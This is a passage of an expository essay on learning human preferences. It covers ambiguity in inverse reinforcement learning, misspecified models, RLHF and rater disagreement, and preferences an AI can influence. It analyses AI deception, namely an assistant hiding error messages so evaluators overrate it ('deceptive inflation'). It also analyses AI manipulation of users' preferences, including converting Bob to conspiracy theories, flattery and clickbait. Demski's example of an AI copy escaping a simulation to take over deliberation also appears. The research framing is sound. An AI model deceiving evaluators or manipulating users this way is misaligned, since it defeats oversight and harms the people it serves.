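Another commenter proposed looking for choices that defeat themselves. Suppose someone trades tokens A and E for B, then B for C, then C for A. They have lost E and gained nothing, which looks like a mistake whatever the tokens are worth. But it is a mistake only if the person didn't enjoy trading and didn't want to get rid of E. A third suggestion was to assume that people are much better than chance at getting what they want. Someone replied that human actions might, for reasons nobody yet understands, be making a terrible future more likely. A machine relying on the suggested assumption might then conclude that people wanted that future.

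A more systematic approach is to learn someone's biases where their goals are known, then apply that knowledge where they aren't. If Harriet plays games for a fixed prize, Robbie can see how she falls short of the best play, and could then look for the same failings in how she diets. Rohin Shah and colleagues tested this two-step approach in 2019 and, according to Skalse and Abate, concluded that it faces significant practical challenges. The theorem also still applies, because the approach works only if someone is right about what Harriet wants in the games and she makes the same kinds of mistakes when dieting as when playing.

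A designer can also assume less about how people err. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses several imperfect demonstrators and a stated limit on how far each one falls short of the best behaviour. Each demonstrator rules out some reward functions, and the method keeps those that none of them rules out. It doesn't need a detailed theory of anyone's mistakes, but it does need the limits, and observation can't supply those either.

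Combining different kinds of signal can resolve some of the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources reduce it whenever each settles something the other can't. Most of the sources they studied leave similar ambiguities in any one environment, so they expect observing people in several environments to help more. An extra signal helps against Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem only if the designer is willing to trust it. If a machine assumes that people usually mean what they say about their regrets, Harriet's regret on Wednesday is good evidence against the rational reading.

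### Are preferences facts?

Armstrong goes further in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, arguing that to say someone has certain preferences is to interpret that person, not to state a fact about the world. People naturally interpret each other as wanting good things and pursuing them imperfectly, because their evolved empathy works this way. A machine without that empathy might predict everyone perfectly and still conclude that humans are fully rational, and Armstrong writes that "it would not be wrong".

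A forum user called Veedrac objected that preferring a happy life to one of pure agony is a fact about a person. Veedrac compared preferences to temperature, which can be represented by numbers that go up or down as things get hotter. Simplicity favours neither scale, but some things are still hotter than others. Similarly, the theorem might show only that many mathematical descriptions fit a person, which wouldn't change the fact that the person likes some things and dislikes others. An observer who fully understood minds would find those likes and dislikes in them. Armstrong replied that a generic outside observer wouldn't attribute any specific set of preferences to humans, but that it is enough for people to attribute them to each other. The task is then to get the machine to interpret people as they interpret themselves.

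Whether Veedrac or Armstrong is right, someone must specify how facts about people bear on what they want, and more data about their behaviour can't replace that step. If Veedrac is right, there is something to discover, but the machine still needs an account of which states of mind count as liking. A mistaken account would conflict with a fact that better science might uncover. If Armstrong is right, the designer has to supply an interpretation as well as a method of learning, and an unusual interpretation would conflict only with the way people see themselves.

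The four readings of Harriet predict the same choices in every situation, but they differ in whether they imply that Robbie should hide the cake or serve it. This difference bears directly on Russell's doubt that a preference can exist if it makes no difference to any possible choice. Russell's test of choosing between films of two possible lives avoids this ambiguity by treating that one choice as free of mistakes. That assumption is reasonable, but it is normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and Robbie could not learn it by watching Harriet.

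## Errors in feedback and in the model of the person giving it

The ambiguities in Harriet's behaviour would remain even if Robbie saw everything she did and recorded it perfectly. Real feedback also contains errors, and Robbie has to interpret it through a model of Harriet that is wrong in places. How much damage an error does depends largely on whether it is in the same direction every time.

### Random and systematic error

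Suppose coffee is worth 0.2 less to Harriet than tea. Robbie estimates this difference of −0.2 from ratings she gives in an app. Her mood varies, which adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2 to each rating. The app also asks her just after she has smelled fresh coffee, which makes every rating 0.5 too high.

Averaging more ratings reduces the random error but not the bias of 0.5. The standard error of the average of n ratings is 2/√n, which is 0.2 after 100 ratings and 0.02 after 10,000. In both cases Robbie's estimate centres on 0.3, which is 0.5 from the true value and has the wrong sign. From the sixteenth rating on, the bias is at least as large as the standard error, and more ratings of the same kind improve accuracy less and less.

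More ratings make Robbie much more confident. Suppose Robbie starts with no opinion, assumes that the ratings are right on average, and sees ratings that average 0.3. Its probability that Harriet prefers coffee is 0.56 after one rating, 0.93 after 100 and more than 0.99999 after 1,000. After 100 ratings, a range that Robbie is 95 percent certain contains the true difference will contain it only about 29 percent of the time. After 400 ratings, that falls to about 0.1 percent. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) gives the general result that when the model is wrong, the true success rate of such ranges can be arbitrarily far from the stated one.

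The ratings alone can't reveal the bias, because a Harriet who preferred coffee by 0.3 and rated without bias would produce the same numbers.

### Growing confident in a wrong answer

*Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits Berk (1966) with the first study of what a Bayesian comes to believe when every candidate is wrong. The beliefs settle on the candidates that predict the data best. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves a version of this in which "best" means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much worse a candidate predicts the data than the true process would. According to *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013), the best-fitting candidate then determines the agent's estimate of any quantity. The agent can therefore settle on a candidate that predicts Harriet's habits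 well but is wrong about what she wants.

An agent that considers only wrong answers can become confident in one of them by chance. Suppose Harriet chooses coffee over tea half the time, but Robbie considers only two possibilities, 80 percent and 20 percent, which are equally wrong. Each coffee multiplies the odds in favour of 80 percent by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each tea divides them by 4. After 100 choices, one drink will be at least ten ahead more than a third of the time. Robbie then favours one wrong answer over the other by at least a million to one, since 4 to the power of 10 is about a million. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes this effect, and adds that if the true rate were 60 percent, the agent would settle on 80 percent exponentially fast.

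One remedy is to make each signal count for less by raising its likelihood to a power below one. With a power of 0.1, a lead of ten coffees gives Robbie odds of 4 to 1 instead of a million to one. Robbie then keeps asking and deferring for longer, but still leans towards the same wrong candidate. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) reviews similar changes to Bayes' rule. It also defends the ordinary posterior, which remains valid under a wrong model for anyone who judges beliefs by how well they predict the observed data. That defence is little help to Robbie, whose task is to serve Harriet well, not to predict her orders.

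### Small errors in the model of the person

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which wrong models of a person still lead to the right conclusions. A learner that assumes people always act optimally tolerates no error in that assumption. One that assumes Boltzmann-rationality still finds the best behaviour when the assumption is wrong, as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often.

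If the learner must also rank all the other behaviours correctly, it can be wrong only about β, the coefficient for how reliably people choose. Suppose Harriet's β is 2 and Robbie assumes 1. Robbie will think all her preferences are twice as strong as they are but will still rank everything correctly. The mistake matters only when Robbie compares her preferences with something on another scale, such as a fixed cost of interrupting her.

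None of the standard models is robust to an error in the discount factor or in how actions lead to new states. A potential that cancels out at one discount factor leaves a remainder at another, as on Harriet's walk to the office, and the learner can mistake that remainder for a preference. In 2022 Skalse and Abate required an exact match in the best behaviour, and presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct result.

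Skalse and Abate's next paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), showed that a small error in the model of a person can lead to a large error in the inferred reward function. It measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all behaviours identically. Any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, can put the inferred reward function about 0.5 from the true one, a distance at which the two are almost unrelated. The same is true of errors about how actions lead to new states. Since published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, a designer will almost certainly get the discount factor slightly wrong.

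They also proved that reward functions with nearly opposite rankings can produce almost identical behaviour. A Harriet who picks coffee 50.1 percent of the time and one who picks it 49.9 percent of the time have opposite preferences, and a tiny error in the record can make one look like the other. This error matters little when the choice is between drinks, because neither Harriet cares much which she gets.

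Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, though they started with a discouraging theorem. It applies when actions vary continuously, as in steering. For any set of demonstrations and any model of the demonstrator, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts and would be most likely to give those demonstrations, but whose preferences are very far from those the learner infers. The proof constructs this person by altering behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist.

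Their positive result assumes that the logarithm of each choice's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters. Roughly, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person,

where the constant c is larger when choices respond more sharply to the reward. Halving the error in the model halves the bound. The assumption can fail even in a simple navigation problem, but the pattern held in every experiment Hong and colleagues ran. Some simulated people were short-sighted or overestimated their control over where they moved. In a game about landing a spacecraft, ten real players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. As the assumed model came closer to how these players flew, the error in the inferred reward fell.

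Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure errors by the distance between parameters. On that measure, a reward function with tiny values is very close to its own negative, although the two rank everything in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward function fits the data best.

The disagreement is partly about how much the designer knows beforehand. In the experiments of Hong and colleagues, the only unknown was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. Candidates that differ only in such a number don't differ by a potential, so the learner can't make the mistake behind the results about discount factors. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the candidates in this way, but warn that the restricted set must still include the truth. A designer can easily ensure this for the position of a landing pad, but not for everything a person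 cares about.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a guarantee for demonstrators who are slightly mistaken about the task. If such a person acts as though pursuing the same slightly wrong objective in every environment, the learned reward works as well in new environments as the person's own behaviour would, apart from the usual error due to limited data. The guarantee doesn't cover people whose mistakes change with their surroundings, as Harriet's do when cake is nearby.

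### Options the person never noticed

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed the cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. If it knew that she had seen only one packet, it would conclude nothing, since she would have bought that packet whatever she valued.

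Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors on small grids where a person demonstrates a route to a goal. Some of the errors did no harm on average. If the robot's only mistake is to assume the person has more or fewer options than they do, and the best route is among both the real and the assumed options, then every case in which the mistake hurts has a matching case in which it helps.

The worst errors occurred when the person could not choose the best route and the robot also overlooked some of the routes the person could choose. Suppose the person can choose only between two long routes through lava and picks the one with slightly less lava. If every other route the robot imagines is shorter and crosses less lava, the robot concludes that the person likes lava and long walks. The average loss in this class was 2.06, compared with 0.23 or less in the two most similar classes. A few extreme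 cases account for much of the average, and the median loss was zero.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot err towards assuming the person has too many options rather than too few. This makes the worst class of error rarer but would not help with the peanuts, where the robot already assumes one packet too many. They also point out that if a person does something the robot had assumed was impossible, the assumption was wrong, and the robot should then fall back on some safe behaviour.

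### Faults that depend on where the agent is

The house robot's error in the shower is also systematic, but it comes from the channel and depends on the robot's location. No agent can cope with every possible pattern of corruption, so the designer has to assume something about it. Everitt and colleagues limit the number of corrupt states and leave the size of the error open. They reject the assumption that the observed reward is never far from the true one because it fails in all their examples. In the shower, the robot observes the maximum reward when the true reward may be zero.

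Their remedy is decoupled feedback, which lets the robot learn about one state while it is in another. The error then varies, because a report about the shower that the robot receives in the kitchen isn't affected by the fault in the shower. Some signals allow this more than others. A supervisor's action compares only the states that the supervisor could reach from the current one. Everitt and colleagues consider stories and occasional careful evaluations by a person the safest of the sources they compare, though an agent might find a place where the only stories it receives are ones that praise it.

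They also propose *quantilisation*, in which the agent picks at random among the states that look good instead of going to the one that looks best. Suppose 50 states show a reward above some threshold and two of them are corrupt. An agent that seeks the highest reward may go to a corrupt state, while one that picks at random among the 50 does so 4 percent of the time. Picking at random gives up some reward, and it helps only if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

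### Rewarding the appearance of success

Evaluators often see only part of what a system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, which Russell co-wrote, analyse what happens in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In this method people compare a system's outputs, a *reward model* learns to predict their judgements, and the system is trained to score well on it. If the evaluators see only an observation o, such as a log file, their judgements reflect what they believe happened:

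apparent value of o = Σ P(what happened | o) × value of what happened,

where the probabilities are the evaluator's own and the sum covers everything that might have happened. With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF trains the system to maximise this apparent value.

The main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose the installation works half the time. A success is worth 6 to the user, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6, and not trying 0. An honest attempt is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5 on average, and an attempt that hides any errors is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 6 = 0. After a hidden failure the log is empty, and the evaluator has to guess whether the assistant hid an error or never tried. If the evaluator gives concealment a probability of 0.1, the empty log appears to be worth −0.6. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5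 × 0.6 = 2.7, far more than the honest attempt. Training therefore favours hiding errors unless the evaluator gives concealment a probability above about 0.83.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the system raises its apparent value by making evaluators overestimate it more. Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In their second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so a sceptical evaluator assumes that the assistant skipped the installation. The assistant therefore learns to print a long log that the user doesn't want. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification* and compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

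Lang and colleagues prove that if each state always produces the same observation, training can fail only through deceptive inflation or overjustification. A policy that training selects but that isn't truly best must show one or both when compared with a truly best policy that training would not select. The proof assumes that evaluators are Boltzmann-rational given their beliefs, which Lang and colleagues regard as optimistic.

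A learner can do better than standard RLHF if it is given what the evaluators saw and believed. In four small tests, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that modelled the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so no amount of feedback on logs can establish how the user values each case. Where no such ambiguity remains, a small error in the model of the evaluator's beliefs causes only a small error in the estimate of value. That is a better guarantee than Skalse and Abate found for models of behaviour, but it covers only errors about beliefs.

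More recent papers propose simpler corrections. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests training the reward model, in some cases, only on what the evaluator saw. A reward model trained on the full record would learn that the evaluator approves of errors the evaluator never saw. *RLHS* (2025) proposes collecting feedback after the results are in, since people are less uncertain about an outcome they have experienced and so harder to mislead. For example, a person who tries to run the software the next day will know whether it installed.

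Evaluators' beliefs about a system affect their feedback even when they see everything it does. For example, an evaluator who assumes that an agent won't slip may approve of a path along a cliff edge, which is a bad choice for an agent that might. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) reports a study in which people's preferences between behaviours depended on how capable they thought the agent was. Simple interventions could change those beliefs. In simulations, evaluators who assumed that the agent would act perfectly from then on often gave worse guidance than they could have.

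### How often raters agree

Most feedback for large AI systems comes from many people, who often disagree. In *TaP* (2025), human raters comparing pairs of responses agreed almost 80 percent of the time on 300 samples, where guessing would give 50 percent. The paper cites a range of 60 to 75 percent for comparison. *Omni-Reward* (2025) gave a small group of PhD students written criteria for each comparison. Their agreement was 0.701 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but this excludes the 15 percent of samples on which they could not reach consensus.

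Some of the disagreement between raters is random error, because people also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68 percent of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called one response much better (73.9 percent) than when they had called it slightly better (58.6 percent). Suppose each person has a settled preference and each answer departs from it with probability e. Two answers then match with probability (1 − e)² + e², which is 0.68 when e is 0.2. Two people with identical preferences and this error rate would also agree only 68 percent of the time. So noise alone could produce much of the disagreement studies find between raters, though ten people are too few to be sure.

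Other disagreements would remain however many times raters repeated the comparison. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted examples of disagreement from two datasets by cause and found that raters differed over how long an answer should be, how to lay it out, matters of taste, and when a system should refuse a request. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that a rater may have no preference and still have to choose an option. The data then don't distinguish that choice from any other.

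High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In *TaP*, language models acting as raters agreed with each other more than 90 percent of the time, more often than people did. Raters who all made Harriet's mistake of 0.5, with no noise, would agree perfectly.

### Pooled ratings as an election

Standard RLHF fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons, using the Boltzmann formula as though a single person had made them all. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what this does when the ratings depend on something the reward model can't see, such as who the rater is. They proved that the reward model then ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. The score of a response a is

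Borda(a) = the average of P(a preferred to b) over all alternatives b.

The result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can assign any score to any response. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that real training uses few comparisons and has to generalise across prompts, which makes the rule harder to see but doesn't remove the need for one.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours from most to least preferred. Two rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. The first row below counts how many pairwise comparisons each colour wins, and each of the other rows changes one thing.

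| Comparisons | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers honestly | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Nobody compares anything with green | 2 | 3 | – |
| The three who like blue claim to like red least | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Red wins although most people prefer blue to it, and it wins only because green, which nobody ranks first, is an option. The last row shows that the three can get the result they want by lying, which Siththaranjan and colleagues identify as a known weakness of Borda count. A rater who understands the rule has a reason to send signals that are poor evidence of their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) predicts this kind of strategic labelling, as well as averages that leave a majority dissatisfied or erase rare but important preferences.

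Pooling also destroys information about how much people care. How often Harriet mistakenly chooses tea can show how strongly she prefers coffee. But if 80 percent of choices favour coffee because four people always choose it and one always chooses tea, the percentage doesn't show how strong anyone's preference is. The tea drinker may have a strong one, for example because of an allergy to coffee.

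Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college advice chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Telling users about a grant for low-income students is a small nuisance to most of them and very valuable to a few. Suppose it is worth −1 to 80 percent of users and +10 to the rest. The average is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so a chatbot aiming for the highest average value should mention the grant. But 80 percent of comparisons go against mentioning it, so a chatbot trained on them leaves it out. No method that uses only such comparisons can always find the response with the highest average value. Pooling comparisons does find it when the hidden differences act like noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every response.

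A different voting rule can fix some of this. *Jackpot!* and *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) consider choosing a response, or a random mixture of responses, that no other beats in a head-to-head vote. In the example, this rule selects blue. *Distortion of AI Alignment* measures the ratio of the best possible average value to the average value each method achieves. For large β, the worst-case ratio is at least about β for standard RLHF and about β/2 for the head-to-head rule. Neither method would select a response that mentions the grant, which loses the head-to-head vote by four to one.

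Siththaranjan and colleagues propose keeping the disagreement visible with a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful, with no label showing which criterion each rater had used. On prompts designed to elicit a harmful response, a standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful response higher 25.1 percent of the time. When their model scored each response near the bottom of its predicted range, that figure was 13.4 percent, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 percent. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) develops the approach with data in which several people judged each pair of responses, so that the model can learn from how evenly they split.

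Someone still has to decide how to use the range. Scoring by the worst cases protects against harmful answers, but it could let the raters who dislike a response most block it. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed to respect diverse values can reduce several acceptable answers to one.

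## Preferences that change or that the agent can influence

So far, we have assumed that the preferences of the people giving feedback stay the same while the machine learns about them. Real preferences change, and a machine that talks to Harriet every day may help change hers. Robbie's learning is uninfluenceable only if the objective depends on facts that Robbie's actions do not determine. If the objective is whatever Harriet prefers at the time, Robbie can change what counts as success by changing her preferences, without altering the objective itself.

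### Plasticity and content recommendation

Russell acknowledges this problem, which he calls "plasticity". It is hard to see how anyone could rationally change their preferences, because the change makes their future self less likely to satisfy the preferences they have now. Yet people must acquire preferences somehow, since newborns lack the rich preferences of adults. Russell suspects that children do so partly by something like inverse reinforcement learning, absorbing preferences that explain how the people around them behave. It is then unclear whether a machine should serve the preferences a person has in 2022, those they have in 2035 or some average over time. The machine might also gradually shape the person's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, much as culture and propaganda already make people easier to govern.

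In *Human Compatible*, Russell claims that social media algorithms change users to make them more predictable, and supports this by noting that people with extreme political views tend to be easier to predict. This explains why manipulation would be advantageous, but doesn't measure whether it happened. A forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, calls the claim "pretty bold and surprising". Russell repeats the claim in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, citing a 2019 magazine article he co-wrote that calls for algorithms to be tested in trials like those for drugs.

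*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, points to better documented effects, such as clickbait in recommender systems and flattery by language models. Both fit the theory that systems influence people when doing so serves the systems' objectives, but clickbait can exploit someone's curiosity without changing what they want. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) treats changed preferences as a side effect of changed behaviour, and calls for a new field of "Preference Science" to study how AI systems change preferences. Changes in preferences and changes in behaviour are hard to tell apart, because a user who clicks on more extreme posts may have developed more extreme tastes or may just be seeing more of those posts. The incentive to influence users is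 well supported in theory, but the evidence Russell gives does not establish the large political effects his book describes.

### The easy and the hard problem of wireheading

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski distinguishes an easy problem of wireheading from a hard one. In the easy problem, the agent's goal is a high output from the box that computes its reward, so it has a reason to rewrite the box. Utility agents and agents that plan with their current reward function avoid this problem because they use the current box to judge possible futures.

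The hard problem arises because nobody can write down everything Harriet wants as a utility function, so the function has to refer to her, for example as "whatever Harriet judges to be good". An agent that scores futures with this function has no reason to rewrite it, but may give a high score to a future in which Harriet has become easy to please. Demski doubts that Dewey's method of making the agent uncertain about its utility function is enough to prevent this. Training the agent not to touch its own circuitry wouldn't prevent it, since the agent could still manipulate Harriet.

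Robbie could manipulate Harriet in two ways, and better learning helps with only one of them. It could flatter her into saying she enjoyed a meal she disliked, but a robot with a good likelihood model would discount that false report. It could also change her so that she really does enjoy the meal. Her report would then be true, and a robot with a perfect likelihood model would believe it.

### Scoring a change of taste

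Suppose Harriet spends her evenings on crosswords and values each evening of them at 1. Robbie could give her a taste for online betting. She sees no value in betting now, but if he did, she would value an evening of it at 10 and an evening of crosswords at 0.

| What Robbie does | Score by her initial preferences | Score by her final preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves her taste alone and supplies crosswords | 1 | 1 |
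| Gives her the taste for betting and lets her bet | 0 | 10 |
| Gives her the taste for betting but supplies crosswords | 1 | 0 |

If Robbie goes by her final preferences, it will turn her into a gambler. If it goes by her initial preferences, it gains nothing by changing her and loses nothing as long as she still gets crosswords. If changing her taste made crosswords slightly easier to supply, Robbie would do it and leave her bored every evening. Averaging the two scores doesn't help, because betting would still score (0 + 10) / 2 = 5 and leaving her alone would score 1.

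The comparison between 1 and 10 also depends on the units, and Harriet's choices don't show how a unit of value to her present self compares with a unit to the gambler she might become. The forum post *Optimisation in manipulating humans engineered fanatics vs yes men* points out that rescaling the possible utility functions changes which one an AI would want people to adopt. If the gambler's units counted for a twentieth as much, betting would be worth 0.5 and Robbie would leave Harriet alone. The post suggests calling a learning process manipulable if people's final values depend sensitively on the values the AI started with.

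If the activity were the violin instead of betting, with the same numbers, many people would want Robbie to encourage her. But her initial preferences give Robbie no reason to do so, and the violin and betting are equally good by her final preferences.

### A model with changing reward functions

Carroll and colleagues built a general model of such cases, which they call a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. It adds a person's *cognitive state* θ to the usual states and actions of reinforcement learning. This covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change both the world and the person, with probability

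P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

and each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ. Different versions of the same person can therefore score the same event differently. A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no plan is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob scores the conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once he becomes a conspiracy theorist, he scores them at 100. Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob would give at each step. Over two steps, influencing him earns −100 + 100 = 0, and leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps, influencing him earns 100 and leaving him alone earns 30, so a system that plans three steps ahead will convert him.

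Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and a permanent change. A system that adds up scores in this way will make the change if it plans far enough ahead and the person's long-run average score would be higher after the change than it could be without it. Even if Harriet's conversion to betting scored −1,000 by her initial preferences, the extra 9 per evening would outweigh that after 112 evenings.

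Planning less far ahead rules out slow forms of influence but can encourage quick ones. For example, a system that considers only immediate clicks will use clickbait, while one that plans further ahead may avoid it because it loses the user's trust later. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored planning further ahead partly for this reason.

### Eight standards and their failures

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for choosing which version of a person should judge each step.

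| Standard | Preferences that judge each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at that step | Rewards changing people when the later gain exceeds the early cost |
| Final | Those the person has at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | Those the person has at the start | Can entrench old preferences or make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had by then without the system | Gives up on helping people change for the better, and can still reward influence |
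| Constrained real-time | Those of that step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic | Those of that step, with no planning beyond it | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | The designer must choose it, and the system may still change people |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

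Under the initial standard, the system can't score better by changing the preferences used to judge it. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and if he recovers by chance, it will convert him back. Updating the system's record of his preferences may not help, since Bob will say he wants to stay as he is.

The initial standard can also push people away from their initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and to remain one, even though he then scores every step at −10. The natural-shifts standard, which resembles the counterfactual construction of Armstrong and colleagues, fails in the same case.

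Using final preferences has some appeal, because people are often better judges of an experience in retrospect. But it gives a system even more freedom to influence people than the real-time standard does. The system would convert Bob even if it planned only one step ahead, because the converted Bob would approve of that step.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised themselves, allows a plan only if

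value of the plan under R_θ ≥ value of inaction under R_θ, for every θ the person could reach.

Among the plans that pass, it selects one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another. Betting does not pass, because by Harriet's initial preferences it is worth 0 and crosswords are worth 1. The violin fails for the same reason, but it would pass if Harriet already thought an evening with it was worth 2. The rule permits changes that the person welcomes both before and after, but it blocks many that people come to appreciate only afterwards.

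Carroll and colleagues conclude that each standard either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are deliberately simple, and each shows only that a standard can fail. In these examples, the system is assumed to know every reward function the person might have, so the failures don't come from poor learning, and knowing more about Bob's preferences wouldn't settle which of them should count.

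A better formula may not settle the question either. In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges now, but once energised she would want them, even for times when she is tired. Her case has the same numbers and possible actions as Bob's, so anyone who favours nudging Diana but opposes converting Bob must be relying on something the model leaves out. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might include it, but they doubt that designers could elicit all such information from people. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without a general theory of whose preferences count.

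### Candidates for a fixed reference

A designer could try to choose a standard that still works when people's preferences change. The simplest candidate is what the person wants now. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Her current preferences favour placing the order, while her earlier ones favour refusing it. If the assistant always serves Alice's latest preferences and plans ahead for what she will want, it also has a reason to soothe her worries about her health until she is content to eat badly.

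Another candidate is people's preferences about how they themselves change. Suppose Harriet assigns −20 to becoming a gambler and +3 to becoming someone who loves the violin. By her initial preferences, betting now scores 0 − 20 = −20, crosswords still score 1, and the violin scores 0 + 3 = 3. Robbie can tell the two changes apart because it has information missing from the earlier table. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model so that reward functions can score changes in the person directly. But an agent can influence these preferences too. Alice's assistant could leave her approving of how it had changed her, so the designer still has to choose the date at which her approval counts.

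Some philosophers would instead appeal to what people would want under ideal conditions. Carroll and colleagues cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to use the preferences people would have if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. They also cite Richard Brandt's ideal judge, who is fully informed, vividly imaginative, impartial and calm. Roderick Firth's version is omniscient. A machine can't observe anyone in such a state, so it would have to infer the ideal preferences from the feedback of ordinary people, whose biases it doesn't fully understand. Even if it inferred them correctly, those preferences could favor a life that the actual person would hate, as in Derek's case.

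Idealised preferences can also bring back Demski's hard problem. Demski imagines an AI that maximises what an ideal society would decide after long deliberation. The society realises that it is a thought experiment and simulates the real world, including a copy of the AI. If the copy could break out of the simulation and take over the deliberation, the AI would have a reason to let it do so and to make the society choose an objective that is easy to maximise. To prevent this, Demski suggests that the AI ignore any influence its actions have on its estimate of the objective.

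In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept idealisation (serving the preferences a person would have if fully informed) as a partial solution. If Harriet stops wanting a drink because she learns that it is harmful, a machine can reasonably serve her better-informed preference. But people also change through drift, by adapting to oppressive or addictive surroundings, or by deliberately taking up a new way of life. In these cases the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, so idealisation gives no reason to favour either.

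Welfare, or how well a person's life goes, could serve as a standard that doesn't depend on their approval. Robbie could not make betting good for Harriet just by making her like it. This standard would also address the problem of people who have learned to want little because little is available to them, which Tan and colleagues trace to the work of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. But philosophers disagree about what welfare is for someone whose preferences change, and a machine with the wrong theory could overrule people, supposedly for their own good. If welfare is getting what one wants, the designer again has to choose between the person's earlier and later preferences.

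### The case against preferences as the target

Tan and colleagues think this search should start instead with values and reasons, because people construct their preferences from them. A preference only ranks one option above another. It doesn't show whether Harriet chose a film because it was beautiful, funny or short, and a machine needs the reason to predict what she would think of a new film. Tan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those standards against each other where possible, and then chooses.

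Sometimes the second stage fails. One of their examples is a person choosing between a democratic country, where they risk severe poverty, and a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may have no preference between the two and still not consider them equally good. A utility function cannot represent this, because it must give one option a higher number or give both the same number. A machine that ranked the countries anyway might steer people towards one before they had formed a preference.

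*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that preference-based models record the result of someone's reasoning but not the reasoning itself, so they tend to treat every change in preferences as equally valid. This would explain why Bob and Diana look identical in Carroll and colleagues' model.

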